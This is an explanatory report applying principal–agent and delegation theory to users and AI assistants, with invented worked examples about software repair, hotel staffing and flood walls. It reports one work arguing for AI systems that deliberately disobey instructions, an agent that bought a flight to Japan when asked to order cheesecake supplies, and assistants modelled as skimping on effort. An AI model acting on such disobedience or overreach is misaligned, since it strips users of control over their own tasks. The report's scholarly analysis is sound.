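# Assistants bound by explicit orders and free to choose when the user leaves the method open

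## Ordering a method or leaving the choice open

A person who gives someone a task can say how to do it or say only what she wants done. A taxi passenger, for example, can tell the driver to take the ring road, which he must then do, or she can give him only the address and let him choose the route. Letting him choose may get her there sooner, because he knows the traffic better than she does, but it may also cost her more, because he earns more on a longer ride. He will choose the route that suits him best, based on both her arrival time and his fare.

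Patients face the same choice with doctors, firms with employees and contractors, and users with AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Economists treat these as cases of the *principal–agent problem*. A principal depends on an agent to act for her, but the agent has his own interests and usually knows things about the task that she doesn't. She can expect to do worse the more their interests and knowledge differ and the fewer ways she has to reward or punish him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the comparison to AI. The people who build an AI system specify a reward for it to pursue, but that reward leaves out part of what they value, much as an employment contract can leave out part of the job.

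In computing, "agent" has come to mean almost any program that acts on its own, so this report calls the agent the *assistant*, whether it is a person or a program, and the principal the *user*. A *method* is a way to do the task, and an *order* is an instruction that names the method. The assistant's *discretion* is the set of methods it may choose from, and *obedience* means carrying out an order even when the assistant would have preferred another method.

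*Governing AI Agents* (2025) sets out a similar pair of rules that lawyers use. An agent must follow every lawful instruction, and must use its own judgement wherever the instructions leave a gap. They nearly always do, since even long written instructions leave the agent something to decide when it acts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) repeats the story of an AI agent that was told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and bought a ticket to Japan to get the ingredients. The simple model below ignores these gaps and treats an order as settling everything that matters to either side.

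### Who moves when

In game theory a *game* is a description of who can do what, at which point, knowing what, and how good each result is for each party. A *payoff* is the number that stands for how good a result is, and an *expected payoff* is the average of the payoffs that may come about, weighted by their probabilities. The game between user and assistant has three steps:

1. The user orders a method or leaves the choice open.
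2. The assistant sees the facts of the task, which the user cannot see.
3. The assistant carries out the order or, if it has none, picks the method with the highest payoff for itself.

Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) uses the same structure for a person who gives a language model a search task and words her request with the model's likely response in mind.

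*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) is the closest match in the literature. In its model, a principal sets a menu of permitted actions, and an agent then observes how good each action is and picks its favourite from the menu. Each action has a value v, which both parties share but only the agent can observe, and a fixed bias b, which both know. The principal gets v and the agent gets v + b. In one example, a firm buys a machine for a specialist to use. The firm's payoff is quality minus price, while the specialist cares only about quality, so the bias towards each machine equals its price. In these terms, an order is a menu with one method, and an open choice is the full menu. The user can also choose any menu in between, such as one that excludes a single method.

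The user in this model cannot pay by results. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces that restriction to Bengt Holmström's 1978 work, in which the principal sets limits, often a range of numbers such as a budget, and the agent chooses within them. In 2010, Mark Armstrong and John Vickers extended the problem to separate projects, but let the principal check what a proposed project was worth before accepting it. In Khodabakhsh and colleagues' model, the principal cannot make that check and can only allow or forbid actions beforehand, roughly like someone who can't read code and has hired a programmer.

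*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives two interpretations of an AI system's payoff. The literal one is that the system's preferences are the rewards it received in training, though those rewards are too complicated for anyone to infer the resulting preferences from them. The game needs only the second interpretation, in which "preferences" is shorthand for the system choosing consistently enough that an outsider can predict it as if it were maximising something.

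### Solving the game from the end

To decide what to do at step 1, the user has to know what will happen at step 3. So the way to solve the game is *backward induction*, which means working out what the assistant would do in each situation it could face at the last move, then treating those responses as given when choosing the first move.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows why the direction of reasoning matters. A businesswoman can earn $1 million elsewhere or enter a market that one firm has to itself. If she stays out, the firm earns $5 million. If she enters, the firm can start a price war that leaves both with nothing, or share the market so that each makes $2 million. The reasoning starts from the last move. Once she is in, the firm prefers $2 million to nothing, so it shares the market, and she enters because she foresees this.

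There is a second *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. The firm plans a price war if she enters, so she is right to stay out, and the firm loses nothing by the plan because she stays out. But the firm would not want to carry out this threat if she did enter, so backward induction rules this equilibrium out.

### An invented example: the software fault

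Suppose a user asks an assistant to repair a fault in a program. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The fault is shallow with probability 0.6 and deep with probability 0.4. The user knows these odds, but only the assistant can tell which kind of fault it is. There are three ways to repair it.

| Method | User's payoff if shallow | User's payoff if deep | Cost to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
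| Quick patch | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewrite | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Stock fix | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A free assistant maximises the user's payoff minus L times its own effort, where L ≥ 0 is the weight it gives that effort relative to her payoff. When L = 0, the assistant's goal is the same as the user's. In the notation of Khodabakhsh and colleagues, the bias is −L for the patch, −3L for the rewrite and 0 for the stock fix.

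An assistant may be reluctant to use a method for reasons other than laziness. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) considers an AI service that must choose one of several language models for a sensitive job, such as summarizing medical records. The service prefers a cheap model, but the user wants a better one and cannot directly observe which model did the work.

An order's value is easy to calculate because it doesn't depend on what the assistant wants. An order to patch is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, an order to rewrite is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, and an order for the stock fix is worth 3. The best order is therefore to patch, which leaves the user with nothing in four cases out of ten.

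For an open choice, begin with the assistant looking at a shallow fault. The patch gives it 10 − L, the rewrite 4 − 3L and the stock fix 3. The patch always beats the rewrite, and it beats the stock fix as long as L is below 7. With a deep fault the patch gives −L, the rewrite 8 − 3L and the stock fix 3. Now the patch never wins, and the rewrite beats the stock fix only while 8 − 3L is more than 3, which means L below 5/3. Three cases follow:

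- Below 5/3, the assistant patches shallow faults and rewrites for deep ones. The user expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, the most that anyone could get for her even with full knowledge of the fault.
- Between 5/3 and 7, it still patches shallow faults but uses the stock fix on deep ones, for 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2.
- Above 7, it uses the stock fix on everything, for 3.

A user who can only order a method or leave the choice open should therefore leave it open up to L = 7. Even at L = 6, where the assistant cares far more about its own effort than most people would tolerate in an employee, the user does better by leaving the choice open, because the assistant knows which faults a patch will cure.

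Suppose the user forbids the stock fix and leaves the other two methods open. The assistant still patches shallow faults. On deep faults it compares 8 − 3L for the rewrite with −L for the patch, so it prefers the rewrite while L is below 4. The prohibition is therefore worth 9.2 up to L = 4 and 6 beyond it, when the assistant patches everything.

| L | Leave open | Forbid the stock fix | Order the patch | Best instruction |
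|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/3 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 6 | Open choice (the prohibition ties) |
| 5/3 to 4 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6 | Forbid the stock fix |
| 4 to 7 | 7.2 | 6 | 6 | Open choice |
| Above 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 | Order the patch (the prohibition ties) |

At the boundaries the assistant is indifferent, and Khodabakhsh and colleagues assume it then does what the user prefers. The other two prohibitions never beat the best entry in any row. Forbidding the rewrite gives 7.2 for L up to 7 and 3 for larger L, and forbidding the patch gives at most 5.6.

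Hajiaghayi and Shin report Holmström's finding that, in his setting, an agent gets more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's. The last column doesn't follow this pattern. The user should ban the stock fix at L = 3 and allow it at L = 5, although the assistant's interests are further from hers at 5. At L = 3, the assistant would choose the stock fix over a rewrite worth 8 to her. By L = 5, the rewrite is no longer an option, and if the user bans the stock fix, a deep fault gets a useless patch.

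The tie above 7 is also somewhat suspect. Forbidding the stock fix is worth at least as much as ordering the patch at every value of L, so a user who can give either instruction never strictly needs the order. Ordering the patch is useful when she can't forbid methods, or when she would have to forbid so many that naming the one she wants is easier.

The prohibition also does well when the user isn't sure what L is. If L is equally likely to be 1 or 8, an open choice averages 6.1, the order to patch gives 6, and the prohibition averages 7.6. Bergemann and colleagues study a much more general version of this uncertainty, in which the designer knows neither the AI's bias nor what it is able to do. She can test the system before she sets its permissions, but an able system can pretend to be less able. If more capable systems are also less biased, she does as well as if she had known the system's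 bias and abilities from the start. If they are more biased, she learns nothing useful from the tests and should offer every system the same set of permitted actions.

The user could instead ask the assistant whether the fault is deep and then order a method, but this helps less than it seems to. Suppose she promises to order a rewrite if the assistant reports a deep fault and a patch if it reports a shallow one. The assistant will give whichever report gets it the method it prefers, so she has in effect offered it a menu of the patch and the rewrite. She could have done the same by forbidding only the stock fix. Khodabakhsh and colleagues rely on the general form of this argument, the *taxation principle*, under which a user can achieve with a menu whatever she can achieve with a fixed, non-random rule for acting on reports.

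She might instead try to change the assistant's objective. In the search task of Immorlica and colleagues, the assistant maximises the user's stated preferences minus a penalty that its designer built in. A user who knows the penalty can cancel it by adding it to her stated preferences. If the software assistant worked this way, she could overstate the worth of each method by L times its cost and get 9.2 at any L. She would have to know the penalty exactly and be able to express any preferences. Immorlica and colleagues also show that when she is unsure which options exist as well, misstating her preferences can backfire.

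With three methods there are only seven menus, few enough to check by hand, but long lists are harder. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that finding the best menu is NP-hard, which means that no known procedure does it quickly for every list. As a shortcut, they recommend setting a limit and removing every method towards which the assistant's bias exceeds that limit. When the values of the methods are independent of one another, the best menu of this sort gives at least a third of the best possible menu's payoff. The values are not independent in the software fault example, because one hidden fact affects both the patch and the rewrite, and for such cases they prove only a weaker guarantee. The shortcut still loses nothing here, because the stock fix is the first method it removes, and either keeping or removing that fix gives the best attainable payoff in every row of the table.

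Menus can also fail badly, however well the user designs them. In another of their examples there are n actions, each worth almost 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise worth nothing. The agent's bias towards each action is so much larger than towards the one before it that it always takes the last action on the menu. With ten actions, someone who could see the values would expect about 0.65, but the principal gets about 0.1 from any menu because the agent never acts on what it knows about the values.

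### One more possible order

When L is above 7, the right to order a method is worth 3 to the user, the difference between 6 and 3. When L is below 7, the right is worth nothing, because she would leave the choice open anyway. Having the right never makes her worse off, and this holds well beyond the example.

Being able to give one more order cannot hurt a user who knows the payoffs and faces no other players, as long as the assistant's free choice does not depend on which orders the user could have given.

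To prove it, write V(open) for the user's expected payoff when she leaves the choice open, and V(m) for her expected payoff when she orders method m. She knows these values, so she chooses the option with the largest. Now suppose she can also order another method, k. Each existing V(m) stays the same because the assistant carries out an order in the same way whatever else she could have said, and V(open) stays the same by assumption. Adding V(k) to these values cannot lower the largest one, so her expected payoff cannot fall. It rises exactly when V(k) is larger than V(open) and every existing V(m).

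Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, state a similar result for all two-player games that fit in a payoff table. A leader who commits first, and whose commitment the follower sees, never does worse for having an extra strategy. As they note, the proof is immediate.

The claim covers additions to the list of orders the user can give, but not additions to the list of methods the assistant may choose. Suppose L is 3 and the stock fix did not exist until last week. An open choice was worth 9.2 before and is worth 7.2 now. Being able to order the stock fix doesn't help the user, so she has lost 2 unless she can forbid it. A new method is usually added to both lists at once, so it is easy to count it as a new option for the user when the assistant is the one who will use it.

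### What the claim takes for granted

The proof requires that V(open) and the V(m) not change and that the user pick the option with the largest value. Five assumptions ensure these conditions.

V(open) depends on the assistant's effort staying fixed. In the example, the assistant always knows whether the fault is deep. If finding out takes work, an assistant that expects to be overruled has less reason to do it. At L = 1, an assistant that hasn't checked will patch everything, and V(open) drops from 9.2 to 6.

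It also depends on the assistant drawing no conclusions from orders, or from their absence. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how much the user cares about a lasting repair. If she could have ordered a rewrite and didn't, it may infer that she doesn't care much. It could infer nothing from her silence when no such order was possible. Some assistants are designed specifically to make broadly this kind of inference. In the assistance game of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the assistant tries to maximise the user's utility, which it has to estimate from a record of her choices. An order is also a choice, so such an assistant would have good reason to add it to the record.

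Obedience keeps the V(m) fixed, but the proof would still hold if the assistant merely responded to each order in a way that the user could predict and that didn't vary with the other orders she might have given. Disobedience changes how much an order is worth. Khodabakhsh and colleagues allow for an outside option, an action that the agent can always take whatever the menu. If the stock fix is that action and the user orders a patch at L = 5, the assistant patches shallow faults and uses the stock fix for deep ones. She gets 7.2, more than the 6 she would get from strict obedience. At L = 8 the assistant uses the stock fix every time, so she gets 3 and her right to give orders is worth nothing. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues for AI systems that depart from instructions on purpose. Such a system would hold standing goals, work out its handler's plan, and decide what to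 do when the two conflict.

The user's beliefs also matter, because she picks the instruction that looks best to her, which is the best one only if her beliefs are correct. Suppose L is really 1, but she has a low opinion of the assistant and thinks L is 8. If she couldn't give orders, she would leave the choice open and get 9.2. When she can order a patch, she expects 6 from the order and 3 from an open choice, so she gives the order and ends up 3.2 worse off than she would have been without that option. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) includes this kind of error in its model of delegation, in which people decide whether to hand a task to an AI by comparing their own best action with what they *think* the AI would do.

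The last assumption is that there are no other players. In a parallel result about information, a lone decision maker who reasons correctly can't be hurt by learning more, since she could always ignore what she learned. But *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives a case in which a player is hurt by having more information, because the other players know she has it and act differently.

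Extra options can do the same damage. Leonardos and Melolidakis point to the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers each name a sum from 2 to 100 without seeing the other's figure. In the usual version, both receive the lower sum, with 2 added for the traveller who named it and 2 taken from the one who went higher. If one traveller can only name 100, the other names 99, and the restricted traveller receives 97. If she can name any figure from 2 to 100, each traveller has a reason to undercut the other, and in the only equilibrium both name 2 and receive 2. Users can end up in a similar position when their assistants meet. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models this situation, with several principals who each leave every move to their own agent and whose results depend on what all the agents do.

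## An employee who can be told how to do the job

The claim that one more possible order can't hurt the user leaves out pay and assumes that the assistant works equally hard whatever orders she could give. Pay and effort both matter in employment, where the user is an employer and the assistant is her worker. The worker wants a wage that makes up for the orders he may get, so being able to give an order can raise the wage she pays even before she gives it.

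### Agreeing to take orders

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist Herbert Simon compared two ways of hiring someone. In a sales contract, the two sides agree beforehand on what the worker will do. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the work later, from a set of tasks Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". Simon designed his model to determine when rational people would prefer employment, and what limits they would put on the employer's authority.

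An invented example illustrates the main considerations. A hotel owner needs one extra worker next Saturday. Either the front desk or the kitchen will be short of staff, with equal probability, and she won't know which until that morning. A day's work is worth 100 to her where staff are short and 40 in the other place. The worker's trouble costs him 20 for a day at the desk and 30 for a day in the kitchen, and he accepts any contract that pays at least his expected cost.

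If they settle the job now, the desk is the better choice. The owner expects 70 from it and pays 20, which leaves her 50. If she hires him to work wherever she says on the day, she always gets 100 and pays 25, the average of his two costs, which leaves her 75.

Now suppose he hates kitchens so much that it would take 90 to make up for a day in one. She would still send him whenever the kitchen was short, because they would already have agreed on his wage and his work there is worth 60 more to her than his work at the desk. He expects this and asks for 55. That leaves her 45, less than the 50 she would get by hiring him for the desk alone, so she does better to rule out kitchen work.

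The advantage of employment over the desk contract is the probability that she will want to move him, multiplied by the difference between her gain from the move and his loss. That is 0.5 × (60 − 10) = 25 in the first case and 0.5 × (60 − 70) = −5 in the second. Employment suits an employer who doesn't yet know what she will need and a worker who doesn't much mind what he does. If she were sure that the desk would be short, the two contracts would be worth the same. With a longer list of tasks, she would pay for the right to order most of them and leave out those he hates more than she needs them.

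Forty years later, Simon (1991) was still asking why most people in a modern economy are employees rather than independent contractors. The hotel example partly answers this, but it's a special case because the owner finds out for herself where she needs help and the worker has nothing to tell her.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

An employer's right to decide may not count for much when the worker knows more than she does. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

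In their model, an employer and a worker can carry out one project or none. All the projects look alike until someone studies them, and some are so bad that neither would pick one blindly. The game has three steps:

1. The employer keeps the right to choose the project or gives it to the worker.
2. Both study the projects at the same time. She learns what every project is worth with probability E, he does so with probability e, and otherwise they learn nothing. Each can raise the probability by working harder, at a cost of gP(E) to her and gA(e) to him.
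3. Whoever lacks the right can make a suggestion, and whoever has it decides.

The employer's favourite project is worth B to her, and the worker's favourite is worth b to him. His wage is fixed, so b stands for things like experience, career prospects or an easier job. If they carry out his favourite, she gets a share α of B on average. If they carry out hers, he gets a share β of b. The payoffs are then:

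| | Employer keeps the right | Employer gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E) | eαB + (1 − e)EB − gP(E) |
| Worker | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − gA(e) |

An employer who keeps the right to decide picks her favourite whenever her research succeeds. When it fails, she approves whatever the employee suggests, because αB is better than nothing. He then has real authority, although she has formal authority. If she gives up the right, he picks his own favourite unless he has learned nothing, in which case he takes her suggestion.

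The worker raises e until the burden of a little more equals the benefit he expects from it. If she keeps the right, his research matters only when hers fails, so he stops where (1 − E)b = gA′(e), where gA′(e) is the burden of a little more e. If she gives it up, his research always matters, but when it fails he can still expect Eβb from her suggestion, so he stops where (1 − βE)b = gA′(e). As long as β is below 1, he works harder when she gives up the right.

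### When the right to overrule does harm

Suppose E is 0.5, b is 0.8, β is 0.5 and effort costs the worker e²/2, so that gA′(e) is e. The worker's effort is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the employer can overrule him and (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.6 if she can't.

Her own research costs are the same either way because E is fixed, so we can leave them out. If B is 1, she gets 0.5 + 0.2α if she keeps the right and 0.2 + 0.6α if she gives it up, so she gains by giving it up when α is above 0.75. At α = 0.9, she gets 0.68 with the right and 0.74 without it.

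The claim about extra orders fails here because the worker's effort depends on what she has the right to order. If his effort were 0.4 either way, she would lose 0.2(1 − α) by giving up the right, because she could no longer overrule him when they both know the projects. His extra effort is worth 0.2(α − 0.5) to her, which is more than that loss when α is above 0.75. Below α = 0.5 she doesn't want the extra effort, because when he learns nothing he follows her suggestion, which is worth 0.5 to her on average.

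She can't get the same result by keeping the right to overrule him and promising not to use it. Once he has done his research, she gains by overruling him whenever she knows of a project she likes better. He works this out in advance, just as the businesswoman in the earlier example worked out that the firm would never start its price war.

Aghion and Tirole describe several ways around this. An employer who deals with many workers over time can build a reputation for stepping in only when a project would lose her money. She can also make projects expensive to reverse once they have started, so that she reverses them only when a lot is at stake. Or she can take on more workers than she has time to supervise. She might prefer to commit to spending her time on leisure, but nobody would believe her. In their model, a firm of the best size is always overloaded in this way.

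The better informed the employer is, the stronger her case for keeping the right. With the other numbers unchanged, the example gives:

| E | Worker's effort if she keeps the right | Worker's effort if she gives it up | She gains by giving it up when α is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.86 |

When E = 0.8, the employer's right to overrule the employee cuts his effort by two thirds, but she can usually manage without him. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep control of the activities they know best from experience.

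The example also depends on α and β being separate numbers. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the probability that employer and worker prefer the same one. With E still at 0.5, giving up the right then changes her payoff by −0.4(1 − α)², which is never positive. If the worker shares enough of her tastes to be trusted with the decision, he also has little to fear from her making it, so giving it to him hardly changes his effort. To benefit, she would need some other gain, such as the time she saves by doing less research herself.

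Giving up the right doesn't always make the worker try harder, either. Suppose everyone knows of another project that is worth 0.6 to him but would lose money for her. If she lets him choose freely, he can fall back on it when his research fails, so research is worth only 0.8 − 0.6 to him and his effort drops to 0.2. Aghion and Tirole suggest forbidding that project beforehand, which brings his effort back to 0.6. Banning the stock fix in the software example is the same remedy.

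They also distinguish their case from ordinary supervision, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as stealing from the company. Closer checking makes people behave better there, but in their model it discourages effort, because the worker's job is to find out what would be a good idea and his employer may reject what he finds.

The right to overrule can also affect what he tells her. Suppose he knows something that would make her research easier. If she succeeds, she picks her favourite, which is worth βb to him, and if she fails, he can expect eb. He therefore helps her only if β is greater than e. In the example β is 0.5 and e is 0.4, so he tells her, but if β were 0.3 he would keep quiet. A worker who holds the right himself always gains by helping her, because he follows her suggestion only when he has nothing better.

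She may also be able to pay him less if she lets him decide. In the example, having the right to decide raises the worker's payoff from 0.28 to 0.38. If his wage is high enough for her to cut it by that 0.1, and he values money and private benefit equally, she gains from giving up the right when α is above 0.5 instead of 0.75. Aghion and Tirole mention clothing, hairstyles and life outside work as decisions that employers leave to workers mainly for this reason, since these decisions matter a lot to the worker and have little effect on how hard he works.

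### Working on someone else's idea

So far the worker's effort has gone into finding a good project, but he also has to carry it out. He may not try very hard if he thinks his employer has picked the wrong one. Zabojnik (2002), in *Centralized and Decentralized Decision Making in Organizations*, argues that it can cost less to motivate a worker on his own idea than on his employer's. So the employer may do better to let him choose the method, even when the employer is better informed.

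Petrova (2003), in *Does Motivation Trigger Autonomy, or Vice Versa?*, sets out a version of this model. There are two projects, each equally likely to be the right one. A project succeeds only if it is the right one and the worker puts in high effort, which the manager can't observe. The manager and the worker each get a private hint about which project is right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worker's hint is correct 70% of the time and the manager's 75%. Success is worth 300 to the manager, high effort costs the worker 63, and she can pay him a bonus for success but can't fine him for failure. If he chooses the method, he follows his own hint and expects to succeed with probability 0.7. A bonus of 90 is just enough to make him work, and she expects 0.7 × (300 − 90) = 147.

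If she chooses, he compares her choice with his own hint. When they agree, he thinks the project has an 87.5% chance of being right. When they disagree, he puts the chance at 56.25% and won't work for a bonus below 112. She can't see his hint, so to be sure of his effort she has to offer 112 every time, which leaves her 0.75 × (300 − 112) = 141 on average. She could instead offer 72, but that is enough only when they agree, and she would expect about 120. She does best to let him choose, although her hint is more accurate than his.

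The result would change if success were worth more than 420, because her better hint would then justify the larger bonus. It would also change if she could punish failure. If she could pay him 91 for success and fine him 21 for failure, he would work on whichever project she ordered, for an average wage of 63, and she would expect 162. In Petrova's version she can fine him, but he dislikes risk, so she has to pay him extra to accept the wider gap between his pay for success and for failure.

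Unlike the employer in Aghion and Tirole's model, this manager doesn't have to give up her right to give orders. Suppose she has promised a bonus of 90 and can still order a project. If she does, the employee works only when he agrees with her, and the project succeeds 52.5% of the time. If she leaves the choice to him, it succeeds 70% of the time, so she won't give the order. His reluctance makes an order worth less to her but doesn't reduce what she gets from leaving the choice to him, so the claim about extra orders still holds.

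Petrova adds a worker who pays no attention to hints. Because he has no view of his own, he accepts that the manager is right 75% of the time, and a bonus of 84 is enough to make him work on any project she names. The manager then expects 162, more than she can get from the worker with opinions. Petrova concludes that firms should give more freedom to workers who are already interested in the task, and that giving other workers more freedom won't necessarily make them interested.

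Effort can also be a reason for an employer to keep the right to choose the project. Helmut Bester and Daniel Krähmer's *Delegation and Incentives* (2008) finds that an employer who takes effort into account is less likely to let the worker choose, and that she should never do so if she can't make him pay for failure. The reason is easiest to see when both know the projects equally well. She can then order the project he would have picked, and he will work just as hard on it for the same bonus. If another project suits her better even after allowing for his effort, she can order that one. Zabojnik's manager can't copy the worker's choice this way, because that choice depends on a hint she hasn't seen.

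### If the worker is a program

Some of these arguments hold even if the assistant doesn't dislike effort. Simon's assumes only that a worker minds some orders more than others. The argument about real authority assumes only that an employer knows too little to improve on the suggestion she is given. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this idea to companies that take advice from AI models. A system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve every decision.

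Park adds a third party, the vendor that trained the model. The company can change its prompts, but it can't change the limits that training puts on the model's recommendations. Park compared Meta's Llama model before and after *alignment training*, in which a developer adjusts a model towards goals such as honesty and avoiding harm. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. A manager with full formal authority to decide may therefore be unable to get the system to produce an argument for the option she needs to consider.

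Aghion and Tirole's finding that the right to overrule can do harm does depend on the worker minding the effort of research. If he didn't mind it, he would learn everything whether or not his boss could overrule him. In the example, she would get 0.5 + 0.5α with the right and α without it, so she could never lose by keeping it. Zabojnik's result wouldn't hold either, because a worker who didn't mind effort would need no bonus to work on a project he doubts.

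Even if a program doesn't dislike work, its effort uses computing time that someone has to pay for and that isn't available for other tasks. But the user loses something by being able to overrule the program only if it, or the company that runs it, puts in less effort when she is more likely to overrule it. A coding assistant that runs the same tests whether or not she can reject its patch doesn't reduce its effort, so she loses nothing by having the right to reject it.

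## An expert whose choices are limited in advance

A user who can't reward good choices can still decide beforehand which choices to allow. Economists call the permitted choices a *delegation set*. In the software example, forbidding the stock fix left a set of two methods. Most of the theory, however, deals with choices of a quantity, such as a budget or a dose, where the obvious limit is a maximum or a minimum. The theory usually assumes that the assistant is an expert who already knows the facts, so his effort isn't a factor.

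### Why there are no payments

Suppose a mayor asks an engineer to choose the height of a flood wall. (The case is invented, but the mathematics is standard.) The town needs a wall between 0 and 1 metre high, with every height equally likely, and only the engineer can work out which. The mayor wants exactly the height the town needs. The engineer wants the wall to be higher by an amount b, because people will blame him for a flood but won't make him pay for the wall. If the town needs height θ and he builds height a, the mayor loses (a − θ)² and the engineer loses (a − θ − b)².

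If the mayor could charge him for height, he would choose the height she wants. Suppose he has to pay 2b per metre, in the same units as his other losses. He then minimises (a − θ − b)² + 2ba, so he chooses her preferred height, a = θ.

Few mayors can fine an engineer according to the measurements the engineer chooses. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, describe the same difficulty as common inside firms, in regulation and in politics. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) explain in *Optimal Delegation* that without payments that depend on the decision, the user can only choose the delegation set. They apply this to a regulator who knows less than the monopolist she regulates, and to the rules of legislatures.

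### The best cap

If the mayor leaves the choice open, the engineer always builds θ + b, and the mayor loses b² whatever the town needs. If she orders a height, the best one is half a metre, the average need. Her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Leaving the choice open is better for her than ordering a height as long as b is below about 0.29.

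Suppose she sets a maximum height c and lets him choose any height up to it. When the town needs less than c − b, he builds what he would have built anyway. When it needs more, he builds to the maximum. The cap therefore works like an order to build to height c that she gives only when the need is above c − b, and the best height for that order is the average need in those cases. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states this condition for a much wider class of problems. Here the needs above c − b average (1 + c − b)/2, and setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b.

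With this cap, the mayor loses b² when the need is below 1 − 2b. When the need is higher, the wall is anywhere from b too high to b too low, evenly spread, so she loses b²/3 on average. For b up to 0.5, her average loss is

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

| b | Open choice | Order for 0.5 m | Best cap | Average loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 m | 0.029 |
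| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 m | 0.075 |

The cap is at least as good as an open choice, whatever the town needs. It matters only when the need is above 1 − 2b. In that case the wall is at most b away from the right height, while a free engineer would always be off by b.

A cap at half a metre is also better than an order for half a metre. If the engineer wants half a metre or more, he builds half a metre, just as he would under the order. If he wants less, the town needs even less than that, so his wall is closer to the right height than half a metre would be. The best cap is better still, until b reaches 0.5. At that point the best cap is half a metre and the engineer always wants at least that much, so he builds the same wall under the cap as under the order.

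Holmström's finding that closer preferences lead to more discretion holds here, unlike in the software example, because the best cap falls steadily as the preference gap b grows.

### Gaps in the middle

Holmström proved in the late 1970s that an unbroken range is the best delegation set in this standard case. As Ball and Gao recount, Melumad and Shibano then let the bias change in proportion to the state. They found that a range is still best unless the bias changes a lot, in which case the user should allow only two choices. Alonso and Matouschek worked out exactly how close the two sides' preferences must be for a range to be best, whatever the pattern of bias.

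The mayor can do better by allowing two extremes and forbidding everything between them than by letting the engineer choose any height. Suppose he favours half-metre walls and wants only a slightly higher one when the need is greater. If he is free to choose, he builds about half a metre every time, and the mayor gets nothing from his knowledge. If she allows only 25 and 75 centimetres, he picks the higher wall exactly when the town needs more than half a metre. Her average loss falls from about 0.083 to 0.021.

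The engineer would have been better off if she had never consulted him, because she would have ordered the half-metre wall he likes. Melumad and Shibano find that this can happen whenever the two sides disagree enough. They suggest this may be one reason the law sometimes limits what decision makers can ask, and why some parties try to avoid talking before a decision.

A gap in the permitted choices can also make an expert gather information. Suppose b is 0.1 and the engineer has to survey the river, which takes effort and may fail. If he learns nothing, he wants to build 0.6 metres, while the mayor would choose 0.5. If she forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.7, an engineer with no results likes those two heights equally. Ball and Gao assume that he settles ties in her favour, so he builds 0.5. He now loses 0.01 more than before if he doesn't know the need, which gives him a stronger reason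 to do the survey, and when he fails she gets the wall she would have chosen herself. When he succeeds, the gap sometimes leads him to build 0.7, but her average loss from this is less than 0.001.

An unbiased engineer would also want 0.5, so a gap around that height would hurt them both whenever his survey failed. Ball and Gao find that, for a range of effort costs, a user does better with a slightly biased expert than with an unbiased one.

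### Projects the user never hears about

Unlike the mayor, who knows which walls the engineer could build, a user often can't tell what the alternatives were. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a user who decides which kinds of project to accept and then waits for an expert to bring her one. She can check the project he brings, but not whether he had others.

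Suppose a shop owner asks her manager to find a site for a new branch. A site in the town centre is worth 10 to her and 2 to him, and one near his house is worth 3 to her and 6 to him. Each kind of site may or may not be available, independently of the other. If she accepts both kinds, he brings her the site near his house whenever there is one. If she refuses that kind, he brings a central site if he can find one. If a central site is available with probability p, refusing gives her 10p on average when she would otherwise have got 3, so she should refuse if p is above 0.3. She will then sometimes go without a branch when she could have had one worth 3. She would prefer to accept the site near his house only when there is no central site, but she would have to take his word that there wasn't one.

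Armstrong and Vickers also consider experts who must search for projects and users who can pay for a good choice. If the shop owner's manager must search for sites, her refusal gives him less reason to look, since he hopes to find the site near his house. If she can pay him, a bonus of just over 4 for a central site would persuade him to propose it when he has both, which would leave her with almost 6 instead of 3.

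*A model of delegated project choice with application to merger policy*, by Vickers and Armstrong, applies the same set-up to competition authorities. An authority can study the merger a firm proposes but doesn't see the ones the firm decided against. By the shop owner's reasoning, the authority may do well to block some mergers that would do a little good, if that makes firms propose better ones.

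### A user who can't say what is likely

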